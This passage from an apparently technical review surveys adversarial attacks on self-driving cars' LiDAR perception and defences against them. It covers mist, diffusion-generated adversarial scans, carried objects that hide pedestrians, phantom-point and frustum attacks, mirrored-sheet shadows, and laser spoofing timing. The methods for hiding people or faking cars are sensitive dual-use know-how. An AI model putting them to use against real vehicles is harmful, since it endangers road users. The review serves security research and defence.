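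Those figures depend heavily on how the researchers attached the mist. In the main test, mist covered two sides of the car at once and succeeded 87.0% of the time against TED, one of the KITTI detectors. Mist on one long side succeeded 61.0% of the time, and mist at the front or rear 55.3%. Turning the mist by 40 degrees cut the success rate on TED from about 56% to between 25% and 32%. On nuScenes, the success rate after the same turn was between 75% and 87%, but there the researchers had loosened the limits on which mist points they kept, setting them at about six times their values in the main test.

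These limits are software settings and do not correspond to any known amount of water. Tightening one of them to a quarter of its value reduced the success rate on TED from 87.0% to 73.2%. The recordings show that mist can hide more than half of a nearby car's points, but the detector results come from a program that adds a favourable amount of mist in a favourable place. Wind and a moving car would make the amount and position harder to control.

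### Adding noise, removing it and steering the result

Newer attacks mostly use diffusion models, which learn by adding noise to real examples and then reversing the damage. Each forward step shrinks the data slightly and adds a little random noise:

xₜ = √(1 − βₜ) · xₜ₋₁ + √βₜ · ε

Here x₀ is the original example, βₜ a small number that sets the noise at step t, and ε random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Many steps combine into a single formula:

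xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε, where ᾱₜ = (1 − β₁)(1 − β₂) … (1 − βₜ)

If a point has a coordinate of 1.0 and ᾱₜ is 0.81, the noisy coordinate is 0.9 plus 0.44 times the noise. When ᾱₜ drops to 0.01, the original coordinate contributes only 0.1, and the result is almost pure noise.

A network learns to look at xₜ and predict the noise ε. If its prediction is ε̂, rearranging the last formula gives an estimate of the clean data:

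x̂₀ = (xₜ − √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε̂) / √ᾱₜ

If the noise in the example was 0.5, the noisy coordinate is about 1.12. A perfect prediction recovers 1.0, and a prediction of 0.4 gives 1.05. The model then moves to a slightly less noisy version,

xₜ₋₁ = √ᾱₜ₋₁ · x̂₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ₋₁) · ε̂

and repeats the process until no noise is left. If it starts from pure noise, it ends with a new example that resembles the training data.

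An attacker can steer this process without retraining the model. Bouras, Makris and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarially Guided Diffusion for LiDAR Range Image Synthesis*, follow each denoising step with a small push:

xₜ₋₁ ← xₜ₋₁ + s · g / ‖g‖, where g = ∇L(xₜ₋₁)

L is the loss of the network under attack, g is the direction that raises it fastest, and s is the strength of the push. The procedure resembles projected gradient descent, but the next denoising step replaces the projection and pulls the sample back towards the training data. Nothing strictly limits how far the sample moves. Researchers call the results unrestricted adversarial examples because an attacker can generate them without having to stay close to an original. The push usually starts late in denoising, since a classifier's gradients give little useful guidance while the sample is still mostly noise.

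### Generating single objects

Dai and Xiao (2024), in *Transferable 3D Adversarial Shape Completion using Diffusion Models*, keep 200 points from part of an object fixed and use a diffusion model to fill in the rest, up to 2,048 points. During the last fifth of the 1,000 denoising steps, the attack shifts the 200 most influential new points to mislead one or more substitute classifiers.

They tested it on airplanes, chairs and cars from ShapeNet, another collection of computer-designed objects. With PointNet as the only substitute, an average of 36.6% of the generated shapes also fooled seven other classifiers. In the same test, the average was 1.2% for Wen and colleagues' surface-following attack and 6.2% for the best older method.

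An extended version of the attack transferred much better. It used three substitutes and averaged the gradients over random subsets of the points, so that it didn't rely on any particular few. Its shapes fooled the five remaining classifiers 90.1% of the time on average. When Dai and Xiao added the same improvements to three older attacks, average transfer reached only 25% to 34%, even though they tested these attacks on a wider set of objects that was easier to attack. Generating the shape therefore seems to help transfer beyond what the extra substitutes provide.

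Dai and Xiao generated 20 versions of each partial shape and kept only those that had already fooled the substitutes, so the 90.1% figure is not the chance that a random attempt works. Each example took about a minute, compared with 1.1 seconds for projected gradient descent. Outlier removal cut the extended attack's success on PointNet from 99.9% to 49.1%, and a defence that reconstructs the surface cut it to 22.5%.

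The extended attack's Chamfer distance was 0.0014, smaller than that of most older attacks. But this distance compares completions generated with and without the push, not completions with a real chair, so it doesn't directly measure realism. Dai and Xiao describe their transferable examples as less natural than white-box ones.

A method from the following year does without substitute gradients. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Adversarial Point Clouds Using Diffusion Model*, compress an object from a different class into a latent code, a short list of numbers that summarises its shape. This code, z, then guides the denoising of the object under attack:

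xₜ₋₁ is drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ(xₜ, t, z) and variance βₜ

To disguise a chair, the attacker might take z from an airplane. The model gradually adds features of the airplane, while a distance penalty at each step keeps the points close to the original chair. Under the stated threat model, the attacker can't see even the target's outputs, although the method description also mentions queries.

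On ModelNet40, the attack fooled three classifiers in 94% to 95% of cases in one comparison and 86% to 87% in another. Its success rate against one of them, PointConv, was 94.5% in the first comparison and 86% in the second. On three ShapeNet categories, success ranged from 64% for chairs to 93% for benches. Removing outliers hardly reduced the attack's success on ModelNet40, which stayed at about 85% to 95%. In the second comparison, the attack's Chamfer distance was 0.017, roughly a sixth of that for projected gradient descent.

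The older attacks did surprisingly well in these tests. Adversarial examples that Zhao and colleagues computed on PointNet with projected gradient descent fooled PointNet++ 70.2% of the time, whereas Dai and Xiao measured 2.1%. The two papers used different datasets, and Zhao and colleagues also doubled Dai and Xiao's limit on the attack, to 0.32. Because Zhao and colleagues had scaled each object to fit a cube with sides of length 1, a point could move by almost a third of the object's size. Transfer rates from different papers are therefore hard to compare.

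Zhao and colleagues tested classifiers on isolated, computer-designed objects, whereas a detector in a car must first find an object among thousands of other points. Their experiments therefore do not support their conclusion that they successfully attacked an "autopilot system" across various scenes and lighting conditions.

### Generating whole scans

Bouras and colleagues attacked full LiDAR scans rather than objects. Their target was semantic segmentation, in which a network labels each cell of a range image with a class such as road, car or building. They generated scenes of 64 by 1,024 cells from a map of the desired labels, using a diffusion model trained on SemanticKITTI, a version of the KITTI drives with a label for each point. To save computation, the model removes noise from a compressed image and then expands it.

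The attack loss is the network's average labelling error over all labelled cells. Bouras and colleagues computed this loss on CENet and tested whether the attack transferred to RangeNet++. By default, the push begins halfway through 50 denoising steps. They also generated each scene without the push from the same initial noise, so any difference between the two versions comes from the attack.

They scored the networks by mean intersection over union (mIoU). For each class, this divides the number of cells that the network labels correctly by the number that either the network or the true map assigns to the class, and then averages the results over the classes. They measured realism by the Fréchet Range Image Distance (FRID), which compares the statistics of generated scans with those of 1,024 real ones, so a lower FRID means a closer match. For comparison, they used SegPGD, a version of projected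 gradient descent for segmentation, to alter the scans after they were generated.

| Attack | mIoU lost by CENet | mIoU lost by RangeNet++ | Chamfer distance | FRID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 106.9 |
| Diffusion, s = 3 | 25.7% | 18.7% | 0.52 | 98.6 |
| Diffusion, s = 6 | 46.8% | 40.1% | 1.02 | 108.6 |
| Diffusion, s = 10 | 64.2% | 58.4% | 1.38 | 136.1 |
| SegPGD, ε = 0.004 | 53.3% | 21.7% | 0.10 | 106.9 |
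| SegPGD, ε = 0.016 | 91.6% | 60.0% | 0.18 | 107.8 |

Bouras and colleagues correctly emphasise that diffusion at s = 6 transfers almost twice as well as the weakest SegPGD attack, with similar realism and only slightly less damage to CENet. The case for diffusion is weaker against SegPGD at ε = 0.016 (the last row of the table), which did more damage to both networks than diffusion at its strongest and kept its scans closer to real ones. Diffusion's remaining advantage is that its scans stay smooth at high strengths, while SegPGD leaves grainy noise across the image.

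The attack can also target a particular mistake. In one example, the goal was to make CENet label road as sidewalk. CENet labelled 35.8% of the road cells as sidewalk, 13.1% as something else, and the other 51.1% still as road.

The percentages in the table don't show that scores on the generated scenes were low even without an attack. CENet scored only 9.19 out of 100 and RangeNet++ only 18.91. Bouras and colleagues explain that both networks were trained on real scans and do worse on generated ones. The common classes are better evidence because the networks could recognise them before the attack. At s = 10, RangeNet++'s score for cars fell from 68.5 to 16.6 and its score for road from 66.2 to 9.0.

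Such low scores on clean scenes also raise doubts about the scenes' realism. Two networks that work on real scans fail on most classes in the generated ones, so the generated scans must differ from real ones in ways that affect the networks. Oddly, the weakest diffusion attack scores as more realistic on FRID than the same scenes without any attack. FRID compares averages over a large set of scans, so a good score does not show that any single scan could exist.

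"Realistic" in this work means statistically similar to the training data. A range image has one physical advantage over an edited point cloud, because it cannot contain two points on the same beam. But to make a real sensor record one of these scans, an attacker would have to rebuild the street, including the road surface, walls and vegetation. A tenth of a second later, the car would have moved, and the rebuilt street would have to mislead the network from the new position too. For now, replacing a whole scan requires access to the car's data.

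### From a text prompt to a test track

In *OBJVANISH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for ways a person could carry ordinary things so that LiDAR detectors miss the person. They used text-to-3D models, which turn a written description into a three-dimensional object and can produce many such arrangements. An attacker could copy these arrangements with real objects.

The researchers first tested six detectors in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Across three scenes, the detectors found ordinary pedestrians 76% to 96% of the time, but only 10% to 38% of the time when the pedestrians carried or stood with objects. Changing the strength of the reflections or removing parts of the body usually had less effect. In a separate simulation, covering the torso made detectors miss the person 80.4% of the time on average, compared with 52.3% for covering the head. An object held against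 the body can hide the points that detectors rely on most and merge with the remaining points into an unfamiliar outline.

The attack then searches for the worst arrangements. Each prompt combines a verb, an object and a position, as in a person "holding an umbrella on the head". The lists contain 7 verbs, 13 objects and 8 positions, which gives 728 combinations. A text-to-3D model turns the prompt into a figure, and a renderer places its points in a LiDAR scene. The search minimises

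L_adv = max(c, 0.1)

where c is the highest confidence among the detector's boxes that overlap the person by more than half. Once c falls below 0.1, the attack gains nothing by lowering it further. Words are separate choices with no gradient between them, so the method gives every word an adjustable weight, blends the prompts accordingly and gradually shifts the weights. A last step matches the generated figure with real objects from the list, so nobody has to 3D-print anything.

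Li and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the detector produced no box for the person, or only one that overlapped the person by less than 10%. In CARLA, their attack succeeded 94.6% of the time against PointRCNN, the detector they had optimised it against. Five other methods scored between 47.5% and 79.3%, including 68.4% for a reimplementation of Zheng and colleagues' attack. Li and colleagues' attack had an average success rate of 87.7% across all six detectors.

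Random prompts from the same lists succeeded 71.0% of the time, compared with 87.7% for optimised prompts. Optimisation therefore added about 17 percentage points, and most of the effect came from giving a pedestrian something to carry. This makes the finding more worrying for ordinary road safety, because people carry bags and boxes without meaning to deceive a car. It also makes the 87.7% weaker evidence for the power of generative attacks than it first appears.

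For the field test, a volunteer carrying the chosen objects walked towards a stationary car with a 128-beam LiDAR and adopted ten poses. Li and colleagues had fine-tuned the six detectors on about 5,000 scans from real scenes. The attack succeeded between 81.6% and 90.6% of the time, depending on the detector. When the person walked across the sensor's view instead, the rates dropped to between 72.0% and 83.2%. Li and colleagues also report success rates of 85.2% to 96.2% for 32-beam and 64-beam sensors, but they mention only the 128-beam LiDAR when describing the set-up.

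Unlike the other attacks in this section, this one worked on people in front of a working sensor. But the test covered only the detector. The car did not move, track the person or decide whether to brake, and a single detection might be enough to make a car react. If the success rates apply to single scans and scans are independent, the person would go undetected for ten scans in a row only 13% to 37% of the time. Misses probably cluster, because a person's pose changes little between scans, so the true figure could be higher. The attack also wasn't designed to fool cameras. Li and colleagues point out that modern cars usually combine cameras with LiDAR, and suggest that future attacks could design the shape and the appearance together.

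### Using diffusion to remove an attack

Diffusion models can also defend a network. If a point cloud contains a small adversarial change δ, adding noise for λ steps gives

x_λ = √ᾱ_λ · x₀ + √ᾱ_λ · δ + √(1 − ᾱ_λ) · ε

Purification slightly shrinks the attacker's change to the point cloud and adds random noise to mask its pattern. A diffusion model trained on clean objects then removes the noise and may remove the attack with it. The noise must be strong enough to disrupt the attack without erasing details of the object.

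*Ada3Diff* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) defends against attacks by adding noise to a point cloud and then removing it, and repeats this cycle four times. To set the amount of noise for each cloud, it fits a plane through every point's nearest neighbours and measures the point's distance from that plane. A high average distance suggests that an attack has roughened the surface, so the defence adds more noise.

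On ModelNet40, six attacks that shifted or added points cut the accuracy of the CurveNet classifier from 92.3% to between 0% and 7.2%. The Ada3Diff defence raised accuracy under these attacks to between 85.4% and 88.5%. Its advantage over earlier defences was largest for strong distortions. Against the AOF attack, Ada3Diff reached 85.4%, compared with 47.3% for a defence that reconstructs the surface. Diffusion itself accounts for most of the improvement, since a version with a fixed amount of noise reached 83.6%.

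An attacker who knows about the defence can design an attack to get through it. Zhang and colleagues tested this by including the purification step in the attack's gradient calculation. Accuracy fell to 72.8%, still far above the 12.6% to 32.0% of four other defences. The calculation has to approximate the gradient, so a better approximation might lower accuracy further.

Ada3Diff also lowers accuracy on clean objects, from 92.3% to 88.4%. Against an attack that would otherwise reduce accuracy to zero, it prevents more errors than it causes only if attackers alter more than about 4% of inputs. Attacks on cars are surely much rarer than that, although an error an attacker chose could be more dangerous than a random one.

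Ada3Diff does little when points are missing. After an attacker deleted 200 important points, CurveNet scored 75.2% with no defence, 78.1% with Ada3Diff and 78.8% with simple outlier removal. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding more noise and extra information about the expected shape, but a model that fills in missing surfaces on a road could also add an obstacle that isn't there.

These tests used isolated objects, so they don't show how well purification works on a sparse driving scan. Purification also has less to correct when the attacker's sample already resembles clean data, and guided diffusion is designed to produce such samples. With the volunteer on the test track, there is no perturbation to remove because every point is a real reflection from a person or a carried object.

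## How do attackers exploit occlusion and LiDAR shadows?

The detector missed the volunteer on the test track because carried objects changed a familiar outline. Attackers can also make a detector report a car that isn't there by supplying only a few LiDAR points. This works because real cars are often partly hidden or far away, so detectors have to recognise them from a few points.

### How 60 points can pass for a car

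Cao and colleagues (2019) needed only 60 false points to make Apollo detect a car just ahead, where a real car returns about 2,000. Sun and colleagues suspected that this worked because some real cars also return few points. In *Shadow-Catcher*, Hau, Demetriou and colleagues (2020) counted an average of 2,040 points on KITTI cars 5 to 10 m away, 117 at 25 to 30 m and 36 at 45 to 50 m. Cars behind other vehicles also return far fewer points.

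To test this idea, Sun and colleagues took the points of 100 partly hidden cars and 100 cars more than 30 m away, and moved each car's points to 5 to 8 m in front of the sensor. No obstacle now explained the missing points, but Apollo 5.0, PointPillars and PointRCNN still detected every car. In 99.5% of cases, the confidence score changed by less than 10% for the partly hidden cars and by less than 7.5% for the distant ones. The detectors fit a box to the visible part of a car without checking whether anything hides the rest, and they largely ignore how far away the points are.

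The attack copies such patterns. Sun and colleagues took some from hidden cars in KITTI and generated others by simulating scans of a partly covered car model. Their laser equipment could add at most 200 points to a real scan, within a horizontal angle of 10 degrees, so they kept to those limits. They then inserted the patterns into about 15,000 KITTI scans. An attack succeeded if the detector reported a vehicle at the chosen spot with a confidence above its default threshold. With more than 60 points, the attack succeeded over 80% of the time on all three detectors, and above 80 points the rate levelled off at around 85%. The attacker doesn't need to know how the detector works or place the points exactly. With placement errors of about 10 cm, the attack still succeeded around 70% of the time.

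Most of this evidence comes from edited scan files. Sun and colleagues produced only two patterns, of 140 and 47 points, with a real laser and sensor in the laboratory. When they inserted the recorded points into KITTI scans, the attack succeeded 98.12% of the time against PointPillars, 87.68% against Apollo and 74.91% against PointRCNN.

The attack worked more often as PointPillars and PointRCNN became more accurate on clean data. Adding phantoms to the training data reduced the attack's success rate from 83.6% to 70.1% on PointPillars and from 88.3% to 79.7% on PointRCNN, but both detectors became over 10% worse at finding the most heavily hidden real cars. A half-hidden car and a sparse phantom can look the same to a detector, so it cannot easily reject the phantom without also missing the car.

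### Checking whether laser beams pass through a car

The difference between the two lies in the surrounding space. Sun and colleagues' first defence, CARLO, takes each box from the detector, divides it into cells 25 cm wide and calculates

f = (cells that laser beams have crossed) / (all cells in the box)

A real car's surface stops the beams, so the cells behind it stay unseen and f is low. A sparse phantom lets most beams through, so f is high. The two ranges did not overlap on KITTI, but the calculation takes about 100 milliseconds per vehicle, as long as a whole scan. CARLO therefore starts with a quicker ratio:

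g = (points behind the box) / (all points along the beams that lead to the box)

Suppose 2,000 beams lead to a box and an attacker places 60 false points in it. If the other 1,940 beams all hit something farther away, then g, the fraction of beams that pass through the box, is 0.97. CARLO uses the slower check only when g doesn't clearly show whether the vehicle is real, which reduces the average time to about 8.5 milliseconds per vehicle.

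CARLO cut the attack's mean success rate from about 80% to 5.5%. It also slightly improved normal detection by removing ordinary mistakes, such as a flower bed labelled as a car. PointPillars' average precision on moderately difficult cars rose from 76.87 to 78.60.

The second defence, sequential view fusion (SVF), changes the detector. It first arranges the points from the sensor's viewpoint, so that a half-hidden car appears next to whatever hides it. A network then estimates how likely each point is to belong to a vehicle, and the detector receives that estimate along with the point's position. SVF cut the mean attack success rate to 2.3%, but it requires retraining and lowered PointPillars' average precision on moderately difficult cars by almost three points.

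Sun and colleagues also attacked both defences with full knowledge of how they work, and the attack failed. The test was fairly narrow because the attack could only move and rotate the whole pattern of points and could barely change the size of the detected box. They accept that an attacker who could inject around 1,500 points would probably defeat any check of this kind.

Attackers can evade CARLO without a better laser by placing the phantom car farther away. In *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021) placed sparse phantoms 30 m away instead of 5 to 8 m, and CARLO made almost no difference. At that distance, a real car returns only about as many points as the attacker can inject, so few beams pass through the phantom. An attacker could start a phantom at long range and move it closer, so that the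 self-driving car's tracker has already accepted it before CARLO becomes effective.

### What a missing shadow reveals

A solid object also hides the ground behind it. Suppose a sensor is 1.8 m high and a box 0.9 m high stands 10 m away. The beam that just clears the top of the box has dropped 0.9 m over 10 m, so it travels another 10 m before it drops the remaining 0.9 m to the ground. The box therefore leaves 10 m of ground without points. For a sensor at height H and an object of height h at distance d, the length of the shadow is

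l = d · h / (H − h)

A car 1.5 m tall at the same distance would leave 10 · 1.5/0.3, or 50 m, of ground empty. An object as tall as the sensor hides the ground behind it out to the sensor's maximum range. Shadows also widen with distance. If the box is 1 m wide, its shadow is 2 m wide at 20 m.

Hau and colleagues built Shadow-Catcher, a program that looks for a shadow, or gap in the LiDAR points, behind every detected object. They first marked shadows by hand in 120 KITTI scenes and found one for 597 of 607 objects (98.3%). The program examines a 20 cm layer above the ground and scores any points inside the expected shadow. Points near the object or the middle of the shadow count most because points near the edges are more likely to be noise.

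In 600 KITTI scenes with a phantom car, pedestrian or cyclist 5 to 8 m away, Shadow-Catcher flagged 94% of the phantoms and 6.9% of the real objects. With about five objects in each scene and ten scans a second, the 6.9% error rate would produce three or four false flags every second. A second step examines how densely points cluster in a suspicious shadow and can correct some of these mistakes.

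Clutter caused many of Shadow-Catcher's errors. A large object behind a smaller one can put points into the smaller one's shadow, so Shadow-Catcher may mistake a real person standing in front of a van for a phantom. About 14% of the genuine shadows contained at least one cluster of points. Shadow-Catcher also missed phantoms in places where the ground was already returning no points.

Hau and colleagues put the reliable range of shadow-based detection at 10 m. Farther away, the ground returns so few points that an attacker can replace nearly all of them. On a sensor that records one return per beam, each false point removes the real point behind it, so a dense enough fake object has a shadow too.

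Hallyburton and colleagues rebuilt Shadow-Catcher and found that it performed much worse than originally reported. With PointPillars as the detector, it rejected 68.0% of real objects, which makes it unusable in a car. They point out that the original work tuned its settings on the test data and used hand-labelled boxes, which are more accurate than a detector's.

### Shadow Hack: a shadow without an object

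*Invisible but Detected* (Kobayashi, Nomoto and colleagues, USENIX Security 2025) presents Shadow Hack, an attack that creates a LiDAR shadow without an object to cast it. A flat mirrored sheet on the road reflects the laser pulses away from the sensor, which leaves an empty patch in the scan, and some detectors report a car there.

KITTI's labels help explain why, since its annotators marked cars even when other objects hid them completely. Of 28,242 labelled cars, 332 have no LiDAR points and about 10% have ten or fewer. A detector trained on these examples can learn to associate an empty patch of ground with a car.

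Kobayashi and colleagues chose the shape of the patch in AWSIM, a driving simulator with a map of Tokyo. The simulator treated the patch as completely invisible to LiDAR. In the first scene, PointPillars falsely detected a car in every scan taken from 11 to 21 m away. At 9 m or less it detected nothing, because the roof sensor cannot scan the ground so close to the vehicle. The attack worked about equally well in four other scenes, and when the vehicle was 1.5 m to one side. It also fooled SECOND-IoU, another voxel detector, but never fooled PointRCNN.

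The attack's range depends on how far apart the laser beams hit the road. With a 128-beam sensor, the attack worked from 4 to 12 m and from 21 to 30 m but failed in between. An attacker would therefore need to know which sensor the target car uses.

For the field test, a stationary 64-beam LiDAR recorded 50 scans of a real sheet from each of five distances. The table shows how often each detector reported a car.

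| Detector | 5 m | 10 m | 15 m | 20 m | 25 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | 0% | 100% | 98% | 0% | 0% |
| SECOND-IoU | 0% | 98% | 0% | 12% | 0% |

The real sheet worked over a shorter range than the simulated one, especially against SECOND-IoU. Kobayashi and colleagues argue that a false car at such distances would trigger emergency braking, but no vehicle had to react in the field test. At 50 km/h, a vehicle goes from 21 m away to 11 m away in about 0.7 seconds, or seven scans. The tracker would have to register the false car and the planner respond to it in that time, and the false car disappears as the vehicle gets closer.

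The choice of training data matters even more. Shadow Hack failed against PointPillars models trained on the nuScenes or Lyft driving datasets, which label only objects with at least some LiDAR points. When the researchers relabelled KITTI by a similar rule, the attack became much less effective. They note that developers may still want labels for hidden cars, because these help a tracker follow a car that briefly disappears. But a detector trained on a company's own data may not have the weakness found in those trained on KITTI.

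Kobayashi and colleagues also tested a system with a camera. The camera detected no car on the sheet, but the attack still worked because the system accepted any object that either sensor reported. This result is weak evidence about cars that require the sensors to agree.

Their proposed defence, BBValidator, raises the bottom of each detected box slightly to exclude the road surface, then rejects the box if it contains too few points. With suitable settings, it stopped all 111 successful attacks in the test and left PointPillars' average precision on KITTI almost unchanged. In the tests with a camera, however, strict settings sometimes made the LiDAR detector miss real vehicles. BBValidator also does little against Sun and colleagues' phantoms, which contain enough points to pass.

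In principle, a shadow check could catch Shadow Hack too. A real car 1.5 m tall and 15 m away would leave the 75 m of ground behind it without LiDAR points, but the road beyond the sheet still returns points.

### Placing false points behind a real car

Many self-driving cars compare LiDAR with cameras, and a phantom on an empty road fails that comparison. Hallyburton and colleagues tested four systems that combine camera and LiDAR. Sparse phantoms like those Sun and colleagues used generally succeeded less than 5% of the time against three of them. The exception, EPNET, was unreliable even without an attack, with nearly 40% of its detections false.

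Hallyburton and colleagues' frustum attack gets around this check. A single camera shows a car's direction but not its distance, so the car's outline in the image corresponds to a pyramid of space, called a frustum, that starts at the camera and widens with distance. An attacker can place false LiDAR points anywhere in the frustum, in front of or behind the real car, and they will line up with the car in the image. In one example, 20 random points about 7 m behind a car moved its detected position back to them, even though the real car had 238 points.

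In more than 75 million simulated attacks on seven perception systems using the KITTI dataset, nearly every car 15 to 40 m away was open to an attack that created a false object. At 35 m, an attack could make about half of the real cars disappear from every system except EPNET. A car counted as vulnerable if any tested combination of point count and distance worked, so a single attempt with fixed settings would succeed less often.

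The frustum attack can also get past the occlusion checks. Hallyburton and colleagues tested the checks with phantom objects placed 5 to 16 m behind real cars, inside the cars' LiDAR shadows. LiDAR beams don't reach that space, so none can pass through a phantom and reveal that it is fake. Depending on the detector, 92.3% to 100% of the successful attacks also got past CARLO, and 90.3% got past the SVF version of PointPillars.

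The false points are still physically impossible, because light from the sensor cannot pass through the real car, reach them and return. Software that detects this contradiction must discard one of the objects. CARLO, a defence against phantom objects, can discard the real one, so an attacker can use it to hide a real vehicle. When Hallyburton and colleagues placed random points behind real cars 50 m away, CARLO treated the points as evidence that the LiDAR beams had passed through the cars, and it rejected more than 40% of the cars.

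There is some evidence that false detections can affect driving decisions, but it comes from separate experiments that each cover only part of the process. Hallyburton and colleagues used a real laser and LiDAR to move a cluster of false points back and forth behind a parked car. They repeated the test with the car moving, but kept the laser and LiDAR still. In a test on KITTI data, they used 65 false points at a time to imitate a car accelerating towards the victim from 35 m away. The tracker accepted eight of ten false detections over two seconds and predicted a collision about one second later. In a simulated motorway scene, five false detections made the car ahead appear to speed away, which could cause adaptive cruise control to close the gap.

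They also recorded a drive in a simulator, added the false points and ran the result through Apollo, which ordered emergency braking. Apollo was not driving the car, so this test doesn't show whether the attack would keep working once the car's own braking changed the view.

In *Researchers successfully fool vehicle lidar systems*, Butcher (2022) reports that Miroslav Pajic, one of the researchers, considers the risk from lasers on ordinary roads small. Pajic is more concerned about military vehicles and about hackers who could use software to insert the points into many cars at once. He suggests using pairs of overlapping cameras, which can estimate distance. Hallyburton told Butcher that no software had yet been properly validated for detecting when cameras and LiDAR disagree or deciding how to respond.

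### Attacking only the parts that matter

*Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack* (You, Xu and Demetriou, June 2026) describes an attack that hides real objects instead of creating false ones. A frustum here is a vertical slice of the scan, one degree wide. Earlier attacks disturbed all the slices across the middle of an object, while this one first identifies the slices the detector relies on most.

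The attacker uses integrated gradients, a method for explaining a network's output, to find which parts of an object most affect the detector. The method moves the object's points in 25 steps from a reference position to their real positions and measures at each step how strongly they affect the detector's output. Adding up the results over thousands of scenes gives one map for all cars and another for all pedestrians. For cars, the important areas lie mostly along the edges of the bounding box. The attacker computes each map once, then looks up which slices to target.

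The attack either deletes the points in those slices or shifts them along their beams, and both methods worked about equally well. The table compares the attack with simulated versions of two earlier ones, all tested against the PointPillars detector. An attack succeeded if the detector no longer found the object.

| Target | Slices attacked | Guided by the map | Earlier attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
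| Cars 5 to 8 m away (nuScenes) | 20 | 96.55% | 73.47% and 78.29% |
| Pedestrians within 20 m (KITTI) | 3 | 97.00% | 73.61% and 74.25% |

A map computed on the KITTI dataset also hid 96.64% of cars in another dataset, nuScenes, and one computed for the detector PointPillars hid 94.84% of cars from another detector, SECOND. An attacker could therefore prepare a map without access to the target car's software.

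These tests altered recorded scans and used only LiDAR detectors. In simulations by You and colleagues, the attack still succeeded more than 94% of the time with aiming errors as large as those measured with real lasers. But aiming is only one of the things that can go wrong when an attacker uses a laser on a real street.

### Searching for hidden objects by their shadows

An object that the detector misses may still cast a shadow, which appears as a gap in the LiDAR points. *Using 3D Shadows to Detect Object Hiding Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Hau, Demetriou and Lupu, 2022) describes a program that looks for these gaps in an area 10 m wide and 30 m long in front of the car. The program traces the beams from each gap back to the sensor and collects the points in between. If those points do not belong to any detected object, it reports an unidentified obstacle.

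In 7,480 KITTI scenes, this search matched 98.4% of the labelled objects in the area to a shadow. About 11.9% of its detections matched no label, mainly because KITTI does not label road dividers and traffic lights, which are real obstacles that the car should arguably know about. However, the program took 36.5 seconds per scene. The researchers also only imitated attacks, by deleting an object from the list of detections, and assumed that a real attack would leave the shadow intact.

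You et al., one of whom also co-wrote the earlier work, rebuilt the program and got at least one false alarm in 60.96% of ordinary KITTI scenes. Because this figure counts scenes, it is not directly comparable with the 11.9%. The false alarms arose because the program often mistook naturally sparse parts of the background for shadows, even though nothing real stood in front of them. This cause is more worrying than the difference in numbers. Dark surfaces, distant ground and wet roads all return few points, so empty ground alone is weak evidence of a hidden object.

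### When occlusion cuts a track short

Occlusion affects the forecaster as well as the detector. A cyclist who rides out from behind a van has only a few recorded positions, so small position errors distort the estimated speed more than they would with a longer track. A 20 cm error adds 2 m/s to a speed estimated from two scans 0.1 seconds apart, but only 0.2 m/s to one estimated over a full second.

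In *Recover to Predict*, Zhou, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested forecasting from short motion records on Argoverse 2, a dataset of 250,000 driving scenes. In the standard task, a forecaster receives five seconds of motion, or 50 positions, and predicts the next six seconds. DeMo, a leading forecaster, became significantly less accurate as the researchers cut the record to 40, 30, 20 and 10 positions. Their remedy estimates the missing earlier motion one second at a time before forecasting, and it improved accuracy at every length.

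Two other studies report gains when forecasters handle missing observations explicitly. *Don't double it* (2026) varied occlusion from 0% to 100% and reduced the final error of the best forecast by up to 18% compared with an earlier model, with the largest gains for hidden vehicles. In *ObsBridge* (2026), 85.4% of the pedestrian records had gaps. For people visible in only one to three of eight past frames, the new method reduced the two reported errors from 0.69 to 0.64 m and from 0.90 to 0.80 m. The recordings are first-person views and do not come from a car's LiDAR, so they mainly show how common gaps can be.

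A missing road user can also affect the car's plan directly. *BeyondSight* (Papais, 2026) describes a scene in which another vehicle completely hides a moving road user. SparseDrive, a system that handles both perception and planning, drops the hidden road user and plans a path across its actual future course. This is one example, but Papais also assembled 600 scenes in which hidden road users come close to the car's planned path.

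Tan, Lei and Ukkusuri (2026), in *Worst-Case Hidden-Vehicle Trajectory Search in Spatiotemporal Occlusion Regions*, looked for the most dangerous vehicle that existing obstacles could be hiding. Their search solves

minimise over h ( maximise over e: J(e, h) )

where h is the hidden vehicle's path, e is the self-driving car's response and J scores how well the car can still drive. The hidden vehicle has to obey traffic law, and it cannot have crossed any area that the car has already seen empty. Remembering 20 past frames instead of one ruled out about 18% of the possible hidden road users. In six of eight Waymo scenes, the search found a path that would hit the car if it kept to its original plan, but the car could avoid the collision by reacting. In the other two, it found no legal path that led to a collision.

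In all of these studies, either ordinary traffic causes the occlusion or the researchers shorten the record themselves. An attacker could try to produce the same effect by parking a van where it hides a junction until the car has almost reached it. Researchers appear to have hardly tested this. A convincing experiment would have to show that a deliberately placed obstruction worsens forecasts or delays braking more than the parked vans and hedges a car passes every day.

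## Can lasers add or erase objects in front of a moving car?

An attacker can shine a laser into a LiDAR sensor to add false points to its scan or erase real ones. For years, researchers had made this work only on sensors that stood still or moved at walking pace a few metres away, so it was unclear whether the attack could threaten real traffic. In 2025, a research team reported testing it on a car driving at 60 km/h.

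### How a false pulse becomes a false point

An ordinary LiDAR treats any strong enough pulse of the right wavelength as an echo of its own light. Every extra 67 nanoseconds of delay puts the resulting point 10 m farther away.

In the simplest attack, the attacker receives the sensor's pulse and sends one back. *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues, 2023) traces this relay method to 2015 and explains that it can only place a false point in the attacker's direction, no closer to the sensor than the attacker is. Suppose an attacker 10 m from the sensor wants to create a phantom 6 m from it. The false echo must arrive 40 nanoseconds after the sensor fires. Light takes 33 nanoseconds to cover the 10 m, so the attacker would have to fire about 7 nanoseconds after the sensor does, before the sensor's pulse arrives at 33 nanoseconds.

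The attacker therefore has to predict the pulses. Older spinning sensors fire in a fixed sequence, so an attacker who detects some of the pulses can work out when the next ones will come. This synchronisation also gives the attacker some control over the direction of the false points, because the sensor assigns each echo to the direction in which its laser was pointing at the time. But the receiver accepts light from only a limited range of angles, so the false points stay within a certain width on either side of the attacker.

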